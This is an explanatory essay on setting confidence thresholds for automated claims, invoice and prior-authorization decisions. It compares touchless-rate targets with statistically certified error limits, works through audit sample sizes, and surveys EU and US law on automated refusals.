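| Highest | 5,000 | 0.2% | 50% | 10 | 0.20% | $17,857 |
| Second | 2,000 | 1% | 70% | 30 | 0.43% | $3,571 |
| Third | 1,500 | 4% | 85% | 90 | 1.06% | $893 |
| Lowest | 1,500 | 15% | 100% | 315 | 3.15% | $238 |

The insurer has a touchless target of 85% and has been releasing the top two bands. Releasing the third band as well meets the target exactly. Released errors triple from 30 to 90, but the released-error rate is still only 1.06%. A manager can truthfully report that about 99% of automated decisions are correct, and that report does not show the 4% error rate in the newly released claims.

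The cut saves 1,500 reviews, or $37,500. Of the 60 errors in the band, reviewers would have missed 18 anyway, so the cut lets through 42 more. It pays only if an error costs less than $37,500 / 42, or about $893. For any band the break-even figure is

cost of a review / (share of errors caught × error rate in the band).

Using the average error rate instead of the band's own gives a badly wrong answer. At 1.06% the formula gives about $3,370, so if an error costs $2,000, the manager will conclude that review is a waste of money. But the 42 extra errors would cost $84,000, more than twice the saving.

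*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* makes the same comparison in general terms, weighing the loss from accepting an output automatically against the cost of review plus the loss from reviewers' own mistakes. It also forbids relaxing the threshold after seeing the test errors, which a manager a few points short of a target would want to do.

The comparison also depends on whose costs are included. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that a lender bears most of the cost of a loan it should have refused, while the applicant bears the cost of a loan the lender should have granted. If a wrong decision costs this insurer $300 in rework and a claimant $5,000, releasing the third band is worthwhile on the insurer's costs alone, but not when the claimant's costs are included.

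*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) gives a real example of an average like this. Experts checked 100 statements in AI-written answers that an automated verifier had accepted. They found five errors, and after weighting the sample the study estimated that 3.2% of all accepted statements were wrong. The error rate was 2.2% among statements chosen at random, but 27.3% (three of 11) among those that a judge in the evaluation had disputed. With so few disputed statements, the true rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 57%, but even the low end is about three times the average. All five errors misstated the limits of a guideline, such as giving a heart-rate limit of 175 instead of 170, and none was a made-up claim.

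### Errors that leave no record

The insurer has an error rate for the third band only because people have been reviewing it. Reviewers catch 42 of the 60 errors, so the logged rate is 2.8% when the true rate is 4%. Once the band goes straight through, reviewers will no longer log any of its errors. If a hospital chain changes its billing codes next year and errors in the band double, the department will have no record of the increase when it next sets the threshold.

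Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, a label being the recorded truth about a case. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) illustrate it with bail in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant, so the recorded outcomes are not a random sample of all defendants. In claims processing the selection is reversed, because the insurer learns the truth mainly about the claims it does not release. Medicine has long had a similar problem, which researchers call verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that a diagnostic test can look better or worse than it is if doctors establish the truth only for patients they select for a definitive examination.

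D'Amour encountered the problem as a graduate student advising a microlending company. When an officer had granted a loan that a model would have refused, the repayment records showed whether the officer or the model was right. There were no such records for loans that the officer had refused and the model would have granted. Without further assumptions, one can only calculate a range of outcomes for those cases, from all of the borrowers repaying to all of them defaulting.

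Lakkaraju and colleagues reduced this difficulty for bail decisions by using differences in leniency between judges. Lenient judges' records cover defendants whom stricter judges would have detained. A single escalation threshold provides no such variation, because it sends either all claims with the same score to review or none of them.

In fraud checks, too, the truth arrives late, through disputes and investigations. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) gives a short proof that, until then, no calculation on a company's records alone can show whether its automatic approvals are right. For any set of these approvals whose outcomes are unknown, the same records are consistent with every decision being right and with every decision being wrong. The company has to assume something about how far past audits still apply to present cases, and a model's confidence scores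 do not supply that assumption.

The gap in the records also affects what a model learns. Suppose it gives high confidence scores to wrong decisions on a certain kind of claim. Those claims skip review, so nobody corrects them, and retraining on reviewers' corrections leaves the mistake in place. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes a similar problem in AI agents where a fast component decides which actions a slower one carries out. If the fast component wrongly gives an action a low score, the agent never tries it and gets no evidence that the score was wrong. The remedy in both cases is to give every claim or action at least a small chance of selection, whatever its score, which for released claims means auditing a random sample.

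### When complaints and second measures correct the target

Supporters can reply that errors come to light because customers complain, suppliers chase missing money and patients appeal, and that a sensible company tracks quality alongside the touchless rate. This is a good reply where people do report errors and the company does measure quality, but those conditions are harder to meet than they sound.

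A complaint reveals an error only if the person affected notices it, loses by it and has a practical way to object. The department must then trace the complaint back to a released case. Underpaid suppliers usually meet these conditions, but a supplier whom the company has paid twice may well say nothing, like the overpaid policyholders in Kerr's insurance firm. Suppose that half of the 60 errors in the third band are overpayments and one in ten of the underpaid claimants complains. The insurer then receives three complaints about 1,500 claims, or 0.2%, which makes the band look as accurate as the best one. Hiding the route to a human employee makes this worse, because it raises the touchless rate and suppresses complaints.

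Appeals have the same one-sided bias, because hardly anybody appeals a payment that is too generous. They can still help detect a sudden change. If complaints about one kind of claim triple in the month after a threshold changes, something has probably gone wrong, even though nobody can calculate the error rate from the number of complaints.

Whether it helps to pair the touchless rate with a second measure depends on the measure. Scheer warns that a good touchless rate can conceal the cost of exceptions and rework, and recommends that departments consider efficiency figures alongside others, such as the exception rate and the share of invoices that match at the first attempt. Those two measures are poor protection against widening the matching tolerance, the shortcut critics fear most, because it improves both of them along with the touchless rate.

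Payment accuracy is a better measure to pair with the touchless rate, but a coarse grading scale can hide a drop in accuracy. Scheer's presentation grades companies that sell products and have used automation for over a year. A touchless rate of 65% to 79% is "good" and one of 80% or more is "excellent". For the share of payments without errors, 98% to 99.4% is "good". If the invented insurer's claims were invoices, releasing the third band would raise its touchless grade from good to excellent. Its accuracy, counting the errors that reviewers miss, would fall from 98.8% to 98.4% but still be graded good, so a manager graded on both measures would still benefit from releasing the band.

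The pairing works much better when the quality figure comes from a random sample that someone other than the manager checks, and when newly released cases have their own figure. A random sample of 200 from all 8,500 released claims would include about 35 from the third band and probably one or two of its errors, too few to distinguish a 4% error rate from a 1% rate. A sample of 200 from that band alone would contain about eight errors.

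America's food-benefit programme shows that a quality measure can even create pressure for more review. States have an official payment error rate, based on intensive checks of a sample of cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) describes how an agency can have an experienced employee review a case before any benefit is paid, because errors corrected then don't count towards the state's rate. States lack the staff to review every case this way, so the study simulates ways of choosing which to check. A touchless-rate target would instead give an agency a reason to remove this human step.

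Checking enough released cases to know their error rate can take a lot of human work. In Deng's simulations on three sets of financial data, which made no allowance for change over time, the system automated between 67% and 84% of decisions, but people still had to examine between 24% and 46% of all events, including audits. On one dataset, the system automated 81% of decisions and people still examined 43% of events, so more than half of the human work was auditing decisions the system had already made. A manager who answers for labour costs as well as the touchless rate will be tempted to cut those audits next, because doing so would not lower the touchless rate.

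## The case for letting an error limit set the rate

A third view, held mainly by statisticians and machine-learning researchers, is that an organisation should decide what released-error rate it can tolerate, rather than set a touchless rate. People check enough of the system's work to find which escalation thresholds stay within that limit, and the organisation releases as many cases without review as the checks support. The resulting touchless rate may be 80% or zero. If it is zero, people keep handling every case until the system improves or somebody gathers more evidence.

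A manager can't meet a goal based on an error limit by quietly lowering a threshold. Some pressure remains, because the manager can still argue for a generous limit or a lenient check, but other people can inspect the figures involved.

### Chow's rule

The idea comes from pattern recognition, the branch of engineering that gets machines to read print and classify images. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best possible rule for a system that is allowed to decline a case. As Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) state the rule in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, the system calculates the probability of each possible answer and takes the most probable one, but rejects the case if that probability falls below a threshold T. Rejected cases typically go to a person.

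In Chow's model, the system should release a case only when the expected cost of a mistake is lower than the cost of rejecting the case. For the invented insurer of the previous section, a review cost $25 and caught 70% of errors. If an error costs $2,000, review is worth paying for whenever the chance of an error exceeds 25 / (0.7 × 2,000), or about 1.8%. The two highest-confidence bands, with error rates of 0.2% and 1%, go straight through, and the bands with error rates of 4% and 15% go to reviewers. The resulting touchless rate is 70%, which follows from the costs and error rates without anyone setting a target.

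Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejection figures alone. If every score is a true probability, 1,000 released claims that each score 0.98 contain about 20 errors, so estimating the error rate would not require audit samples.

Real scores are only estimates, and Fumera and colleagues show that when they are off, a single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off. A system may be overconfident about one kind of case and too cautious about another, so one threshold releases too many of the first and too few of the second. They propose a separate threshold for each kind, and tested this on farmland images that software had to sort into five classes, such as sugar beet and bare soil. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy at every rejection rate up to 20%. The experiment is less convincing than the theory, because the researchers fitted the thresholds to the same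 data on which they compared the methods, which favours using five thresholds over one. But the advice is easy to apply to a claims department, which has no obvious reason to use the same threshold for dental check-ups and spinal surgery.

### From a cost to a limit

Chow's approach needs a numerical penalty for each error and each rejection, and often nobody can supply one. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that hands control back to its driver. It is hard to say how much worse a missed hazard is than an unnecessary handover. It is easier to choose an acceptable error rate and then work out how much the machine can do within it.

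Engineers were already working this way in the 1990s. *Learning Algorithms for Classification* (LeCun, Jackel and colleagues) compared programs for reading handwritten digits partly by the share of digits each had to reject to keep its errors below a set level. Banks applied a similar standard to cheque readers, considering a machine worth having once it could handle half of all cheques with less than 1% error. LeCun, Bottou, Bengio and Haffner (1998) described one that was reading several million cheques a day. The banks used this minimum rate to decide whether to buy a machine, so it gave nobody a reason to accept a doubtful reading.

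El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name "selective classification" for this approach. Their "coverage" is the touchless rate r, and their "risk" is, in the simplest case, the released-error rate e. They imagined a system that is given an error limit, say 2%, and a small set of examples, and releases as many cases as it can while staying within the limit with high probability. They also found that a limit of zero can be useless, because for a common family of classifiers, any system that must never be wrong has to reject every case on some sets of data.

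Geifman and El-Yaniv turned this into a working method for neural networks. They took a trained network and about 5,000 images with known answers, sorted the images by the network's confidence, and searched for the lowest confidence threshold at which a statistical bound on the true error rate still met the limit. On a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the network was right 93.5% of the time when it classified every photograph. With a 1% error limit, it classified 78.6% of new photographs and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a 5% limit, it classified 96% and got 4.9% of those wrong.

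*Learn then Test* (2021) uses the same kind of bound but treats each threshold as a hypothesis to test, and Cho and Sun built on that approach. These methods do not guarantee savings. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that the earlier work on selective classification does not jointly certify the error rate, the share of cases released and the system's benefit, and proposes a method that does. A company planning next year's staff would want all three certified.

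### When a limit and a target differ

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) show in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that, under ideal conditions, an error limit is nearly the same as a touchless target expressed in other units. They compare three problems: minimising total cost, as Chow did; releasing as much as possible within an error limit; and making as few errors as possible while releasing at least a given share. Businesses had set touchless targets of the third kind for years, but the researchers knew of no earlier formal definition of the problem. Given the exact probability of error for each case, all three problems have the same form of solution, which is to release cases below some level of risk and reject those above it.

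An error limit and a touchless-rate target lead to different results when conditions change or nobody knows the risks. For example, a claims system may become less accurate when clinics start using new codes. If the department keeps its touchless rate at 85%, errors will rise. To hold the error rate at 1% instead, it has to release fewer claims without review. This protects claimants only as long as the department keeps measuring the error rate.

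A limit on the average error rate can also let through cases that are riskier than the limit, because very safe cases offset them. Franc and colleagues prove that the best rule under such a limit generally has a cut-off above the limit. If the invented insurer sets a limit of 2%, it can release its three safest bands, 8,500 claims with 90 errors, plus about 615 claims from the lowest band, where 15% of decisions are wrong, before the average reaches 2%. Chow's rule, with errors at $2,000 each, would have sent all 615 to a reviewer, along with the entire third band. An insurer that wants to avoid releasing such risky claims can apply the limit to each band separately or derive its cut-off from costs.

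The opposite problem arises when people make more mistakes than the limit allows. In a yearly survey by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, employers describe workplace injuries in their own words, and people or software then convert each description into codes. If a worker slipped while mopping a gym floor and broke an arm, the codes would record janitor, fracture, arm, fall and floor. In *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, bureau economist Alexander Measure compared the codes produced by software and by the usual human process with those a panel of experts gave to 1,000 cases.

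| Code | Software agreed with the experts | Human process agreed with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 74.3% | 68.3% |
| Nature of the injury | 88.2% | 82.0% |
| Part of the body | 87.4% | 84.6% |
| Event | 61.7% | 52.2% |
| Source | 65.8% | 62.7% |

With a 5% limit on released errors, the bureau could probably have automated only a small part of the event coding, and people would have gone on doing the rest and getting about half of it wrong. The bureau more sensibly looked for the threshold that gave the best overall quality. For each possible threshold, it combined the software's codes above the threshold with human codes below it and compared the mixture with the experts' codes. The automated share is still a result of this procedure, but the standard is total error instead of released error. A fixed limit on released errors makes most sense where a person who handles the escalated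 case will usually get it right, or where a wrong automated outcome is worse than a wrong human one.

### How Cho and Sun choose a rule

Cho and Sun consider AI systems that may try several times before settling on an answer, a complication that earlier work on image recognition did not face. One language model, the generator, writes an answer. A second, the verifier, scores it between 0 and 1 and comments on it. If the score reaches a threshold, the system releases the answer. Otherwise the generator revises it, and after a set number of failed attempts the task goes to a human expert. A release rule therefore consists of two numbers, the threshold and the limit on attempts.

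Lowering the threshold or allowing more attempts can never reduce the share of tasks released, but either change can raise or lower the released-error rate. Cho and Sun prove this with an invented example of three tasks with three drafts each, in which each task's second draft is wrong and its first and third are right. The drafts score 1/3, 2/3 and 1 for Task A; 0, 2/3 and 1 for Task B; and 0, 0 and 1 for Task C.

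| Threshold | Task A releases | Task B releases | Task C releases | Released-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | third draft | third draft | third draft | 0 |
| 1/2 | second draft | second draft | third draft | 2/3 |
| 1/4 | first draft | second draft | third draft | 1/3 |

The touchless rate is 100% in every row, so a manager watching that figure would not see the error rate rise from zero to two-thirds and then fall to one-third.

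To choose a rule, the company first runs a pilot. It gives each pilot task one of the candidate thresholds at random and runs the system until an answer passes or the attempts run out. An expert then judges the answer that passed, because a judgement of the third draft is little evidence about a rule that would have released the first. If the answer passed on the fourth attempt, the judgement counts for every rule with that threshold and a limit of four or more attempts. The pilot ends when the experts have judged a preset number of answers.

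Next comes a test of each rule. Let α be the tolerated error rate, R the number of judged answers that the rule would have released, and B the number of those that were wrong. The test starts from the pessimistic assumption that the rule's true error rate is exactly α and calculates how likely so few errors would then be:

p = P(Bin(R, α) ≤ B).

Bin(R, α) stands for the number of errors in R independent answers when each has a chance α of being wrong. With α = 5%, 120 judged answers and one error, p is the chance of seeing at most one error, which is 0.95^120 + 120 × 0.05 × 0.95^119, or about 1.6%. A rule with a 5% error rate would seldom make so few errors by luck, and a rule with a higher error rate would do so even less often.

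Testing more rules makes it more likely that an unsafe one will pass by luck. If 30 independent rules all had error rates of exactly 5%, and each had a 5% chance of passing its test, the chance that at least one would pass is 79%. A company that then picked the most productive rule that passed would quite likely pick an unsafe one. Cho and Sun therefore fix the total chance of approving any unsafe rule, 10% in their study, and divide it among the candidates before the pilot begins. Three thresholds and up to ten attempts give 30 rules. Each of the three rules that allow all ten attempts gets about 1.1%, and each of the other 27 gets about 0.25%.

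The procedure adapts a 1979 method by the statistician Sture Holm. It tests the rules in order, starting with the one whose p is smallest relative to its share. If p is within the share, the rule passes, and the remaining rules divide the whole 10% in proportion to their shares. Testing stops at the first failure, and every remaining rule fails too. The rule in the example above has a p of 1.6% and would fail if it came first. If there were no errors among the 120 answers, p would be 0.2% and the rule would pass.

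The company takes the approved rule with the highest estimated touchless rate. If no rule is approved, every task goes to an expert. Cho and Sun prove that the chosen rule keeps within the error limit with a probability of at least 90%, even though the company used the same pilot to test the rules and to choose among them. The proof holds even if the verifier's scores are poor, but the company will then have little or nothing to release.

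### The financial questions

Cho and Sun tried this on questions about company reports. One question was how fast a division's service sales grew in the year its product sales were highest. To answer it, the system had to find that year (2018) in one row of a table, take service sales for 2017 and 2018 from another row, and calculate the change, a fall of 1.75%. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers and a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, scored them. GPT-5.4 mini's first answers were right 54% of the time and its tenth 89%, so releasing everything after ten attempts would have meant an 11% error rate, more than double the 5% limit.

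They set aside 1,000 questions for the final measurement and drew the pilots from another 7,495, repeating the procedure 30 times for each pilot size. For comparison, they tried simpler rules that use no expert judgements and release an answer after several high scores in a row.

| Rule | Touchless rate | Released-error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Error limit, 1,000 expert judgements | 2.50% | 1.20% |
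| Error limit, 3,000 expert judgements | 17.50% | 1.20% |
| Error limit, 5,000 expert judgements | 24.17% | 1.20% |
| Three scores in a row of at least 0.90 | 86.90% | 8.17% |
| Five scores in a row of at least 0.90 | 81.60% | 6.74% |
| Three scores in a row of at least 0.95 | 82.10% | 7.43% |
| Five scores in a row of at least 0.95 | 76.90% | 5.72% |
| Three perfect scores in a row | 1.30% | 0% |
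| Five perfect scores in a row | 0.10% | 0% |

The figures of 2.50% and 24.17% are averages over repetitions that mostly released either nothing or 25% of the questions. With 1,000 judgements, the procedure approved nothing in 27 of the 30 repetitions. In the other three, it approved a rule that allows ten attempts and requires a perfect score, which releases 25% of the questions. With 5,000 judgements, it approved that same rule in 29 of the 30. A company running one pilot would therefore probably automate either nothing or a quarter of its work, rather than 2.5%, and the extra judgements would improve its chance of automating a quarter.

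So many judgements were needed partly because most of them concerned rules other than the one eventually chosen. The pilot divides the tasks among three thresholds, and far fewer answers reach a perfect score than reach 0.90 or 0.95. The touchless rates in the table imply that at most about 130 of the first 1,000 judgements applied to the chosen rule.

The simpler rules failed in two ways. Requiring repeated scores of 0.90 or 0.95 released most of the work but broke the limit, which means the verifier kept giving high marks to the same wrong answers. Requiring repeated perfect scores released almost nothing. Cho and Sun mark both perfect-score rules as meeting the limit, but the rule of three perfect scores released only 13 of 1,000 answers. All 13 were correct, which excludes only error rates above about 21%, so that rule may or may not be safe.

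The error-limit method also left much of its allowance unused, with errors at 1.2% against a limit of 5%. No cutoff was available between 0.95 and a perfect score. A verifier with more finely graded scores near the top might have allowed a rule that released more.

Two features of the study probably make the result look steadier than it would be in a company. At the largest size, each of the 30 pilots drew at least 5,000 of the same 7,495 questions, so they overlapped heavily. Cho and Sun also removed 377 questions, about 4% of the total, because they could not reliably establish the right answer. A company can't remove its ambiguous cases, because customers will keep sending them.

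The study's results on 1,676 harder questions show that a rule can be safe even if no one can prove it. The rule that allowed ten attempts and required a perfect score was wrong in only 1.48% of the answers it released, but the procedure never approved it with a 5% limit and 800 expert judgements. With a 10% limit, the procedure approved it in 22 of 30 repetitions. Extra attempts can help or harm. At a threshold of 0.90, 13% of answers that passed on the first attempt were wrong, compared with 25% of those that passed later. Among answers that first reached a perfect score on a later attempt, only two of 238 were wrong.

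### How many cases people must check

The arithmetic is simplest for one rule fixed in advance and a sample with no errors. If the true released-error rate is α, the chance that n randomly chosen released cases are all correct is (1 − α)^n. To support the statement "the error rate is below α" at 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%:

(1 − α)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α).

For a 5% limit this gives 58.4, which rounds up to 59 cases. For a small limit α, the number of cases is close to 3 / α, so a limit ten times as strict needs about ten times as many checks.

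One error in the sample changes the condition, because the test must now cover the chance of one error as well as none:

(1 − α)^n + n × α × (1 − α)^(n − 1) ≤ 0.05.

| Statement to support at 95% confidence | No errors found | One error found | Two errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released-error rate below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Released-error rate below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Released-error rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

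A single error therefore raises the number of checks by almost 60%. The company should decide on the sample size before checking any cases. If it finds one error in the first 59 cases, then checks 34 more and stops at 93 if those are clean, it gives the system two chances to pass. A system with a true error rate of 5% would then pass 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

A sample of more than 59 cases would also be wise. A system with a true error rate of 1%, well below a 5% limit, gets through 59 cases without an error only 55% of the time. If the company plans from the start to check 93 cases and allow one error, the same system passes 76% of the time.

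The number of expert judgements needed depends most on the distance between the true error rate and the limit. In one of Cho and Sun's simulations, with a limit of 10%, reliably reaching the desired touchless rate took 600 judgements when the true error rate was 5% and 16,300 when it was 9%. The number grows roughly with one over the square of the distance, and Cho and Sun prove that no method of choosing which answers to judge can avoid this. More accurate software therefore needs fewer expert judgements before it can be approved.

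Whether such a pilot is worthwhile depends largely on volume. If judging an answer takes as long as doing the task, 5,000 judgements take as much work as a 25% touchless rate saves over 20,000 further tasks. A large health insurer would handle that many quickly. A firm that receives 2,000 invoices a year would need ten years, and it couldn't support an error limit of 0.1% even by checking every invoice for a year.

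### When the guarantee lapses

Cho and Sun's guarantee applies only if the generator and verifier stay as they were in the pilot. If the supplier replaces either model, the pilot's evidence is about a system the company no longer uses. A new verifier may give perfect scores more freely, and even a better generator may write more persuasive wrong answers that the old verifier lets through. The error rate may well fall after an update, but the pilot can't show that it has. The cautious course is to keep the old version running while people test the new one, and to treat a changed prompt or a new data source the same way.

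The cases can change even if the software doesn't. Alves and Vermeersch's scorer, at an unchanged threshold, let through 5% errors on familiar questions and 12% on unfamiliar ones. Sometimes the score responds to the change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025) shows that software assigned 26% of occupation codes in 2014 and 90% in 2019. That share fell to 65% in the 2020 survey, and the shares for all five other kinds of code also fell.

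The pandemic is the most likely reason for the drop, though the bureau gives none. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Effects of COVID-19 Pandemic on Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, the bureau coded COVID-19 cases under a residual heading for viral diseases "not elsewhere classified". The National Safety Council (2021) noted that 32% of the cases with days away from work in 2020 fell under other diseases. Software trained on fractures and falls would have had little basis for coding such cases, and either it gave them low scores or the staff chose to code them by hand, both of which would be sensible. A department with a 90% touchless target would have missed it that year unless it lowered its threshold, just when the cases had become least familiar. The share of occupation codes was back at 89% by 2023.

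A company can't rely on its scores to fall when they should, so it needs to keep auditing a random sample of released cases. Because the sample is random, it also supplies the missing outcomes for those cases. Suppose people check 100 released claims every month and raise an alarm if they find four or more errors. If the true error rate is 1%, a false alarm occurs about once every four and a half years. If an update pushes the rate to 5%, there is a 74% chance that the first monthly sample raises the alarm and a 93% chance that at least one of the first two does. After an alarm, the company can raise the threshold or send every claim to people until a new pilot supports a new rule.

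An audit catches errors only after the decisions have gone out. An insurer that releases 8,500 claims a month at a 5% error rate sends out 425 wrong decisions in the month before anyone notices, and then has to find and correct them. Weekly samples, or a larger sample in the first weeks after an update, would shorten the delay. A smaller rise in the error rate, such as from 1% to 2%, is harder to catch, and the monthly sample will probably miss it for several months.

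The calculations also assume that cases are independent, and claims and invoices often aren't. If an insurer checks 300 claims from 30 clinics, ten from each, and the software either understands a clinic's way of billing or doesn't, the insurer has in effect made only 30 observations. Finding no errors in 300 independent claims would support an error rate below 1%, but finding none across 30 clinics supports only a rate below about 10%. It helps to draw the sample from as many sources as possible and to check new suppliers separately.

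The experts' judgements matter just as much. If the people who check the sample notice only 70% of its errors, a result of "below 5%" means the true rate is below about 7%, and tired or hurried checkers would widen the gap. The bureau's ordinary coding process was too unreliable to serve as the standard. By the bureau's figures, its human coders, even with regional and national reviewers behind them, agreed with the expert panel on the event code barely half the time. Had the bureau graded its software against those coders, it would have counted many correct codes as errors and some wrong ones as correct.

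Finally, the binomial test counts every error equally, whatever it costs. Two systems might each get 1% of released cases wrong. Every error by the first is a $20 underpayment. Nine in ten of the second system's errors are also $20 underpayments, but the tenth costs somebody $50,000. The average cost per released case is 20 cents for the first system and about $50 for the second, but both pass the same test. The severe error occurs on average once in 1,000 released cases, so a sample of 59 has about a 6% chance of containing one and a sample of 299 about a 26% chance.

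Franc and colleagues' version of the problem allows for this by limiting the average loss instead of the error rate. That is right in principle, but a sample that contains no severe errors is little help in estimating their average cost. A company could set a separate limit of 0.1% for severe errors and check at least 2,995 cases to support it. Even that limit would permit about eight severe errors a month at an insurer that releases 8,500 claims a month. Where people can tell in advance which cases could go badly wrong, it takes less work to send all of those to a person, whatever their score, and use the error limit to set the rate for the rest.

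## The case for keeping human decisions on refusals whatever the rate

An error limit, even a separate one for severe errors, lets software refuse people if it is accurate enough. Many patient advocates, doctors and legislators object that a person should make, and be responsible for, any decision to refuse treatment, credit or benefits, whatever the effect on the touchless rate and even if the software would make fewer mistakes.

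### Why refusals are different

American patients often need their insurer's approval before treatment (prior authorization). If the insurer approves a scan that the patient didn't need, the insurer usually bears most of the cost. If it wrongly refuses one, the patient has to pay for the scan or contest the refusal while ill. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of refusals that year in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the federal insurance programme for older people. Insurers partly or fully reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals. People who appeal presumably have stronger cases, so the reversal rate is weak evidence about the other 88.5% of refusals, but it would be surprising if all of those were right.

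Supporters also care about the reasons for a refusal. A patient's doctor can telephone the clinician who refused a scan, ask why, and point out something in the notes. Software can also produce a fluent explanation, but the fraud agent described earlier often did so for wrong verdicts. A named clinician can be made to defend the decision and could lose their licence.

The case for having a person decide refusals is weaker if it rests only on responsibility, because an insurer can be legally responsible for its software's refusals without any individual signing them. A clinician adds something only if they have enough time and authority to overrule the software.

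### Software that can approve but not refuse

The usual compromise lets software approve requests by itself but sends every request it would not approve to a person. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests, of which 900 deserve approval. Its software, working alone, would wrongly refuse 18 of those and wrongly approve five of the other 100. Its clinicians, working alone, would make more errors of both kinds. Under the compromise, the clinicians see only the 113 requests that the software did not approve. They correct nine of the 18 wrongful refusals but mistakenly approve ten requests that the software had rightly stopped.

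| Who decides | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful approvals | All errors | Touchless rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians decide everything | 36 | 10 | 46 | 0% |
| Software decides everything | 18 | 5 | 23 | 100% |
| Software approves, clinicians decide the rest | 9 | 15 | 24 | 88.7% |

The clinicians are less accurate than the software, yet adding them halves the number of wrongful refusals. The invented figures affect the size of this gain but not its direction. A patient is refused only if the software doesn't give approval and a clinician then refuses, so the clinicians can remove wrongful refusals but can't add any. The software's lower error rate is therefore a poor objection to this design. A better objection is that wrongful approvals triple, total errors rise slightly, and 113 patients wait for a clinician.

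The design also caps the touchless rate at the share of requests that the software approves. An insurer can meet a higher target only by approving requests it would otherwise have refused, so the pressure that critics of touchless targets describe then leads to careless approvals rather than refusals.

Careless approvals can cause harm. AHIP's *Improving Prior Authorization for Patients & Providers* (2025) argues that prior authorization helps prevent dangerous drug interactions and needless radiation from CT scans, and cites an estimate that 25% of American health spending is unnecessary. AHIP's policy chief has also said that premiums would rise 5% without prior authorization. AHIP represents insurers, but customers do eventually pay for wasted treatment. Instant approval can also help a dishonest clinic, which could vary the details of a false request until one version passes, then reuse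 it. Auditing a sample of automatic approvals is the natural protection, and the sample can be larger for clinics whose requests have changed suddenly.

### European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) summarises the current rule as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as contractual necessity and explicit consent. Under those two exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for health data.

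Article 22 does not distinguish approvals from refusals, but national law can. Germany's 2017 data protection act puts the approve-only design into law by permitting fully automated decisions under an insurance contract when the customer's request is granted.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a decision falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR if a human signs it off. A German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, and noted the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. An organisation can therefore still fall under the rule if an employee makes the final decision but nearly always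 follows the score.

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite Article 22. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the new text would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments were also reluctant. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains a compromise that their negotiators received in April 2026. It kept the prohibition but eased the contract exception, so that automation could count as necessary even if a person could have made the same decision. That would matter a great deal to an insurer, since a person can decide almost any claim. The governments agreed their position on the whole package in October, but White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks had to wait for the European Parliament to settle its own. The existing Article 22 still applies.

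Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, watching for the tendency to trust a machine too much, and being able to override or stop them. People often cite it as a requirement for human decisions, but it doesn't require anyone to approve each output, except for some biometric identification. The high-risk list includes systems that assess credit or eligibility for public benefits, and systems that price health insurance, but it does not expressly mention a private insurer's decisions on claims.

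These duties, originally due to apply in August 2026, have also been postponed. The amending regulation entered into force on July 27, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for the listed uses.

### American law

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, comes closest to the approve-only design. Software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity, and only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may decide that care is unnecessary. If the law barred only denials, an insurer could leave a request pending for weeks or approve half the treatment without formally refusing anything. Software that helps with these decisions must also use the patient's own history and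 circumstances, and may not rely solely on group data.

Other states have since passed similar laws, but these require different amounts of human work. Nebraska prohibits using an algorithm as the sole basis for a refusal on grounds of medical necessity, which still allows a clinician to agree with the algorithm most of the time. Texas forbids reviewers to use an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". Arizona's law, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such refusal individually and exercise independent judgement.

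Since 2024, federal rules for Medicare Advantage have required insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, the physician's recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or other professional with suitable expertise must review a refusal before the insurer issues it. Under guidance from CMS, the federal Medicare agency, insurers may use software to help predict how long a patient will need nursing care, but they may not end that care based on the prediction alone.

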